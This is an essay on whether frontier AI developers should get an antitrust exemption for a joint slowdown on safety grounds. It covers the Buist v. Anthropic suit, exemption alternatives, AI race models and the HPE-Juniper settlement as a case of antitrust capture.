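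Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman may have meant only ordinary safety work, which is usually lawful. Still, these companies were evidently willing to cooperate to some extent despite antitrust law.

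### The response in Washington

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* also reports FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's doubts about the companies' sincerity. But someone who expected a disaster within a year could sincerely want both safety rules and an antitrust shield, because companies might reach an agreement faster than a law could pass.

Ferguson's suspicion is still reasonable. A cartel has to restrict output without its members being sued and stop newcomers from supplying what the members hold back. An exemption would protect the members from lawsuits, and badly designed safety rules could keep newcomers out. The two requests together therefore deserve more scrutiny than either would alone, whatever the companies' motives.

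The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline. A slowdown would give the leading developers a moat only if it also applied to challengers, or if the leaders also agreed on something else, such as refusing to sell computing power to anyone outside the agreement. Otherwise, a smaller developer could use the time to catch up.

Congress had been more receptive. According to Gold, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. The exemption had not become law by 18 September, when opponents of the slowdown went to court.

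### Four subscribers sue

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they ask for triple damages and a court order stopping the alleged agreement.

Their theory of harm is that competition keeps improving the product, so subscribers get less for their money if competitors agree to improve it more slowly. As a rough example, if 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a year's slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them, they lose $240 million, and triple damages come to $720 million.

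The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. The complaint also doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

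Stan notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, so that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". This is the weakest part of the case, because executives can praise an essay without promising one another anything, and each might have decided to slow down anyway. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work, but they would still have to show that the work included a limit on progress. They also sued six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for it to delay any product.

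The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts accept that argument, companies will be safer never asking whether their plans are lawful. That would also hurt antitrust enforcers, who would hear about fewer agreements in advance.

If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, the companies will have trouble defending it as a safety measure. The *Professional Engineers* decision rules out the argument that competition itself is too dangerous. The companies could say that subscribers benefit from a safer product, but the strongest reason for a slowdown is the danger to people who don't subscribe. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

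### Why companies might need permission

The first argument for an exemption is that competition pushes companies to lower their safety standards. In July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

Suppose two developers are the same size. An accident at either company would hurt both, so each developer values a slowdown by one of them at $1 billion and a slowdown by both at $2 billion. A developer that slows down alone loses $3 billion in profit to the other. If they slow down together, neither takes the other's customers, but each loses $0.5 billion because its new products arrive later. The table gives one developer's gain or loss, compared with both going at full speed.

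| | The other slows down | The other goes at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | +$1.5 billion | −$2 billion |
| It goes at full speed | +$4 billion | 0 |

Each developer makes more money by going at full speed, whatever the other does, so both do, although each would be $1.5 billion better off if both slowed down. Felstead, writing in Lawfare, quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify, which is what a sincere company in this position would say.

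An exemption would let the two developers agree to slow down but would not make them keep the agreement. Once one has slowed down, the other can still make $4 billion by secretly speeding up again. Amodei sees this problem and calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts they would be enough. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

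Slowing down alone may also be easier than it looks from the numbers in the table. Anthropic's recent six-week delay needed no agreement. A company with a comfortable lead can delay briefly without falling behind, though perhaps not for a year or two.

The second argument, which Felstead made in an earlier Lawfare article, is that fear of antitrust scrutiny deters even useful cooperation. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise against joining a safety project that would probably survive in court, because the company would pay for years of litigation while the public would get most of the project's benefit. The *Buist* suit will give lawyers more reason to advise this, even if the plaintiffs lose.

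However, most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Only an agreement to limit progress clearly needs further legal protection.

### Why an exemption is dangerous

The table would describe two oil producers equally well. Each would profit if both cut production, because the price would rise, but each is tempted to keep pumping. The oil producers gain at their customers' expense, while the AI developers may also be protecting the public. An outsider can't easily tell from the agreement alone whether it protects the public or benefits the developers at their customers' expense, and it can do both.

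Even people who want to encourage collaboration between AI competitors tend not to support agreements to slow down. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the antitrust agencies that collaboration between competitors can be good for competition. It proposed judging each project by whether it is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. A pacing agreement would probably fail that test, because its purpose is to slow innovation.

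A slowdown also hurts the leading company less than one that had hoped to overtake it. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf exaggerates when he writes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since embedded evaluators could find something embarrassing. But if the companies set the limit themselves, they will be tempted to choose the date and the definition of progress that suit them best.

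Exemptions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Congress exempted the truckers' rate bureaus in 1948, and in 1982 a commission was still studying how truckers set rates. An AI exemption passed during a few frightening months could stay in force long after the companies had solved the problem that justified it, and by then they would have built their plans around it.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of November 2026 also preferred guidance from the enforcers to an exemption. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another pointed out that officials can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope". The Chamber doesn't name the experts or give a count of their votes, so the survey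 is better evidence of the arguments than of how many antitrust experts hold each view.

### Options short of a general exemption

Several of the Chamber's experts suggested business review letters. To get one, a company describes a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out, and the department replies by saying whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC's advisory opinions are similar. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and the agencies can reply quickly when they choose to. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about health and safety cooperation against COVID-19 within seven days.

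A letter would suit a shared testing project, but the department is unlikely to approve a limit on output, which courts usually treat as illegal per se. A letter also doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. The companies would still be exposed to such lawsuits, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a backstop, especially when the department answers to a president who might favour one of the companies. One of the Chamber's experts who recommended letters also wished they had more confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

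Officials could instead convene the talks. Even Hanley and Rao, who oppose the exemption, want an interim structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Having an official in the room might discourage companies from discussing prices, but it would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that government employees had known about the programme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity.

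Congress could also pass an exemption that expires and requires the companies to publish minutes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already has a version of this for voluntary agreements that serve national defence. The government sponsors the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose. The permission lapses after five years unless officials renew it. A company that follows the rules has a defence against antitrust suits unless the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

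Five years is far too long for AI, where a few months can change which company leads. An exemption for a single pause could last six months, after which the companies would have to justify another. They could publish who attended each meeting and what they agreed, and give the technical details only to the government. Meeting minutes would also help a later plaintiff. If the companies said they were pausing because of cyberattacks but had discussed subscription prices, the exemption would not cover that discussion.

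Finally, Congress could order the slowdown itself. Amodei moved towards this in November, when he proposed a legal waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. An order also deters cheating better than an exemption does. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to be caught and fined more than $2.5 billion would profit more from complying than from speeding up.

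| Option | Who sets the pace | If safety becomes a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Each company, unless the letter approves a joint limit | States and private plaintiffs can sue at once; the Justice Department can change its mind |
| Government-convened talks | The companies, with officials present | Antitrust applies in full |
| Temporary exemption with minutes | The companies, within the terms Congress sets | Plaintiffs must show that the conduct was outside the exemption, or wait for it to lapse |
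| Slowdown ordered by law | Congress or an agency | Antitrust covers anything the companies agree beyond the order, but not the order itself |

Letters and convened talks leave the most room for antitrust action if safety becomes a pretext, but they would not protect the joint slowdown that Amodei wants. An order seems better than an exemption for that purpose. Under an order, the companies would have no reason to negotiate the pace with one another, so any private deal about prices, customers or computing power would remain open to a lawsuit.

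The companies could lobby for an order with a limit that froze their lead, and *Noerr* would protect them from antitrust liability for doing so. But the limit would be public, so challengers could read it before Congress voted, and the companies couldn't change it privately afterwards. If Congress couldn't pass an order in time to prevent a serious danger, a six-month exemption for one specified pause, with an exception for pretext like the one in the Defense Production Act, would be a tolerable substitute. A broad exemption with no end date would not be tolerable, because the companies could decide for themselves what counted as safety and nobody could challenge them in court.

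## How reliable would antitrust be as a backstop?

Keeping antitrust law in force for AI companies would protect the public only if someone enforced it in time and a court could order a useful remedy.

### What a court can order

A court that finds an antitrust violation can stop the conduct, award damages or break up a company, but it can't order a developer to make a model safe.

Supporters of a backstop reasonably reply that antitrust has a different job, which is to stop exclusion and collusion. Collusion can involve more than prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

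Antitrust law could therefore apply to a secret agreement among AI developers not to offer stronger safeguards than the agency required. It could not apply to a developer that cut corners on its own, and the *Noerr* doctrine would protect developers that lobbied together for a weaker standard.

### Five years for a search engine

The federal case against Google over its search engine took almost five years from filing to remedy. The table lists the case's main dates alongside the models OpenAI was offering at the time.

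| Date | Google search case | OpenAI's leading model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The Justice Department sues | GPT-3, then four months old |
| September 2023 | The trial begins | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google illegally maintained a monopoly | GPT-4o |
| September 2025 | Mehta decides on remedies | GPT-5 |

ChatGPT did not exist when the department sued, but by the time Mehta chose remedies, he had to consider how they would affect competition from chatbots. He restricted Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed. In a separate case over Google's advertising technology, the judge also refused a break-up and ordered changes in conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

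A start-up with enough money for 18 months could not wait that long. It could ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct while the case continues, but it would have to persuade a judge before a full trial. Merger review is faster because it happens before the companies combine.

Antitrust can deter a company before anyone sues. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by illegally shutting out a rival, and the rival would lose $500 million. If the rival has a 30% chance of winning triple damages, the developer should expect to pay $450 million on average. Even if it pays five years later, that is worth about $280 million today at a 10% discount rate, still more than the $200 million gain. But deterrence fails if the developer expects to gain billions by staying ahead for those five years, and damages will not revive a competitor that has already gone bankrupt.

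### Would more competition make the race worse?

Antitrust is meant to keep competitors in the market, but more competitors may increase the pressure to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

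Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to that team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore stay behind only if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a stronger competitor cuts the lead to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

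Adding teams usually shrinks the best team's lead over the second best. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lead averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With *e* at its maximum of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The paper also finds that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, so having developers publish their capabilities could increase the danger.

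The model assumes one race with one winner, and it omits lawsuits, regulators and customers who might leave an unsafe developer. If an agency could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10%, however many teams took part. The race is therefore a weak argument against antitrust if a competent safety agency is also at work.

The argument is stronger if the agency has become lax, because new competitors would then face the same weak rules. If the agency instead uses strict rules to exclude newcomers, antitrust could let more competitors in with much less risk. Enforcers can also reduce the conflict by tolerating useful cooperation. Law360 reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

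### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

Companies can pressure antitrust officials as well as regulators. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second and third largest American suppliers of wireless networks for businesses and other large organisations. Together with Cisco, the largest, they had more than 70% of the market. Less than two weeks before the trial, the department settled and let the merger go ahead.

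A group of states later obtained testimony and emails about the negotiations, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail in its *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). HPE had hired three well-connected lobbyists. One of them, William Levi, had helped find candidates for senior Justice Department jobs after the 2024 election, and he testified that those candidates probably included several officials who later dealt with the case.

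Lawyers in the department's Antitrust Division wanted the merged company to sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE refused and appealed to two higher-ranking officials, Chad Mizelle and Stanley Woodward. Woodward then agreed to a much weaker settlement, which required HPE to license some of Juniper's software and sell Instant On, a product line mainly for smaller businesses. An expert for the states put Instant On at 0.1% of the market. An HPE executive sent Woodward a draft of the statement in which the department was supposed to explain the settlement's effect on competition. According to William Rinner, a division official, the department's only significant change was to remove a promise about prices.

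In July 2025 the department dismissed Rinner and Roger Alford, the division's second-highest official, for "insubordination". In a speech the next month, *The Rule of Law Versus the Rule of Lobbyists*, Alford (2025) accused Mizelle and Woodward of having "perverted justice". He claimed that lobbyists with little antitrust expertise were appealing to officials above the division, and that political connections were deciding cases. He said he had no reason to think the White House was involved. He later testified that Gail Slater, who ran the division, had told him that the lobbyist Mike Davis threatened to destroy her job if she didn't approve the settlement.

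A department spokesperson dismissed the speech as "the delusional musings of a disgruntled ex". According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ ‘Perverted Justice’ in HPE Deal, Dismissed Official Says*, the spokesperson said the department had settled on the merits, including national security concerns that intelligence agencies had raised with its leaders. But another of HPE's lobbyists had met the CIA's deputy director about five weeks before the settlement, so those concerns may not have been independent of the lobbying. A frontier AI developer could similarly argue that the United States needs the company to stay ahead of China.

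Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. Judge P. Casey Pitts found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with national security officials and that the department should have disclosed the other remedies it considered, but he approved the settlement in August 2026. The merged company would have about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts generally presume a merger is illegal, so the department might have lost at trial. If Pitts had rejected the settlement, the department could also have dropped the case and let the merger proceed without conditions.

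*HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that legal experts wondered whether the Tunney Act still had any force. Ghosh, in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, takes the court's approval of the settlement as a sign that the Act remains viable. The Act brought the lobbying to light but gave the judge no way to make the government litigate the case.

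This episode fits Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture better than most. HPE plainly tried to change the department's position, and the position moved towards what HPE wanted. It is less clear what the public interest required, because the market share was moderate and some of the division's staff may have advised against suing.

### The division's leadership since

Slater resigned in February 2026, although KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that the department's leaders pushed her out. Her acting successor was Omeed Assefi, who had met HPE's lobbyists at a private club during the case. *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* (Godoy, 2026) reports that by June he was planning to leave. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Woodward, who had negotiated the HPE settlement, then took direct charge of the division without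 a formal announcement.

In July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, the FCC's general counsel, to head the Justice Department's Antitrust Division (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Nominates FCC Lawyer Adam Candeub to Head Antitrust Division at Justice*, 2026). Several Democrats questioned his independence at the confirmation hearing, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*.

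Woodward argues that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). He has a point, since voters can hold a president, but not a career lawyer, responsible for enforcement. But if appointees can overrule career lawyers, a company that wins over the right appointee can overcome the objections of everyone who has studied the case.

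### Older doubts about antitrust

Economists suspected antitrust of serving private interests long before the HPE case. *The Causes and Consequences of Antitrust* (1995), a collection edited by Fred McChesney and William Shughart, applies the economic theory of regulation to antitrust enforcers. One study in the collection found that the FTC was more likely to drop cases against companies based in the districts of congressmen who sat on the committees overseeing the agency. The cases against those companies may simply have been weaker, but Stigler would have predicted this pattern.

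*Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (William Baumol and Janusz Ordover, 1985) describes a different danger, that companies may sue to protect themselves from better competitors. One of its examples is a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota that Chrysler opposed. A venture that raised car prices would have let Chrysler raise its own and profit, so Chrysler's opposition suggests that it expected tougher competition.

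The same reasoning applies when a large AI developer sues over a merger between two smaller ones. It applies less well when a start-up sues over exclusion, because exclusion would hurt both the start-up and its customers. Triple damages encourage both kinds of suit, so preserving private enforcement for AI would mean accepting some bad cases.

### When a second check helps

Suppose large developers try to use safety rules to exclude a rival in a way that antitrust law forbids, and the agency fails to stop them 50% of the time. If antitrust fails 30% of the time, and its failures are independent of the agency's, both fail only 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3).

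But the same lobbying or president might influence both the agency and antitrust enforcement. If the agency fails half the time and antitrust fails in 80% of those cases, both fail 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8). Antitrust must then fail in at least 40% of all cases, so it is also less reliable overall than in the first example.

| Checks on the developers | Chance that the exclusion succeeds |
|---|---|
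| Agency alone | 50% |
| Agency and independent antitrust enforcement | 15% |
| Agency and federal antitrust enforcement that usually fails with it | 40% |
| The same, plus states and private plaintiffs who stop half of the remaining cases | 20% |

If successful exclusion would cost the public $10 billion, independent antitrust enforcement would save $3.5 billion on average, and dependent enforcement would save only $1 billion. If fear of antitrust also prevented safety cooperation worth $2 billion, only independent enforcement would be worth keeping. Adding enforcement by states and private plaintiffs would raise the saving in the dependent case to $3 billion and make antitrust worth keeping there too, as long as the added enforcers did not deter much more cooperation.

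The states have already acted as an independent check in one case. The Justice Department and many states had sued Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster. In March 2026, weeks after Slater's departure, the department settled during the trial without making the company sell Ticketmaster. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, 33 states and the District of Columbia continued without the department and won on every claim in April. Alford had asked in his 2025 speech whether this case would be the next casualty of lobbying. The timing does not prove that lobbying led to the settlement, but the jury's verdict suggests that the department gave up a strong case.

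States can also settle for too little. In July 2026, twelve states sued to block Paramount's $81 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the Justice Department had cleared. *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that they settled in September and that many critics thought the terms too weak. State attorneys general have limited budgets, and most are elected and need donors. Still, a company would have to win over many attorneys general from both parties to be safe from state lawsuits.

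Private plaintiffs don't answer to any government, although a company can pay them to settle. Federal judges have life tenure and need no favours from developers, but they can't start a case. An AI statute would therefore make the checks least dependent on each other by preserving the rights of states and private parties to sue.

### Other protections against capture

Several other protections could do part of what people expect antitrust to do, and some also help when an agency is too lenient.

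| Protection | Helps when rules exclude rivals? | Helps when safety enforcement is weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Yes, if companies impose the restriction | Only if companies collude |
| Liability for harm | Hardly | Yes |
| Funded public advocates | Yes, if they represent small developers or customers | Yes |
| Limits on the revolving door | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Sunset dates | Yes | No, and they may weaken it further |
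| Review for harm to competition | Yes | No |

Liability law lets people sue a developer whose model harms them, even if the agency approved the model, unless Congress makes approval a defence. However, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $500 million. Liability would therefore give the developer too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

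In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed public advocates under the name "tripartism". A public interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same power to sue. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that grew too close to the industry might lose it. In the HPE case, such a group could have objected when the negotiations moved away from the division's staff, and could perhaps have continued the suit after the department settled.

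For AI, a levy on developers could pay for one advocate for safety and another for small developers and customers, because these interests will sometimes conflict. The advocates would need security clearances and strict duties of confidentiality. They might block sensible compromises, which is a reason to let them challenge a decision but not veto it.

Revolving-door limits such as a waiting period might not have stopped Levi from lobbying, because his influence came partly from helping to choose officials. A useful rule would also cover people who recruit an agency's leaders. Job moves alone are also poor evidence of leniency. Slater is joining a corporate law firm, according to Law360's *Gail Slater To Join White & Case After DOJ Ouster*, although she had resisted HPE's proposals.

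A sunset date makes a rule expire unless Congress or the agency renews it. This suits rules that restrict entry, such as a computing threshold that has come to cover ordinary start-ups. It works poorly for inspections and incident reports, because a company that wanted weaker oversight could get it by blocking their renewal. Congress could give the approval requirements an end date and make the reporting duties permanent.

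Competition review can cover government-imposed restrictions, which antitrust courts can't address. In an April 2025 executive order, *Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers*, President Trump directed federal agencies to identify rules that create monopolies or unnecessary barriers to entry. He directed the FTC's chairman to recommend, in consultation with the attorney general, which to repeal or change. A similar review could examine an AI safety rule before it took effect, when changing it would cost companies least.

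Reviewers who considered only competition would object to almost any safety rule that cost money, so when they object, they should have to propose an alternative that gives the same protection with less harm to newcomers. The agency could reject the proposal but would have to publish its reasons, which an excluded developer could use to challenge the rule in court.
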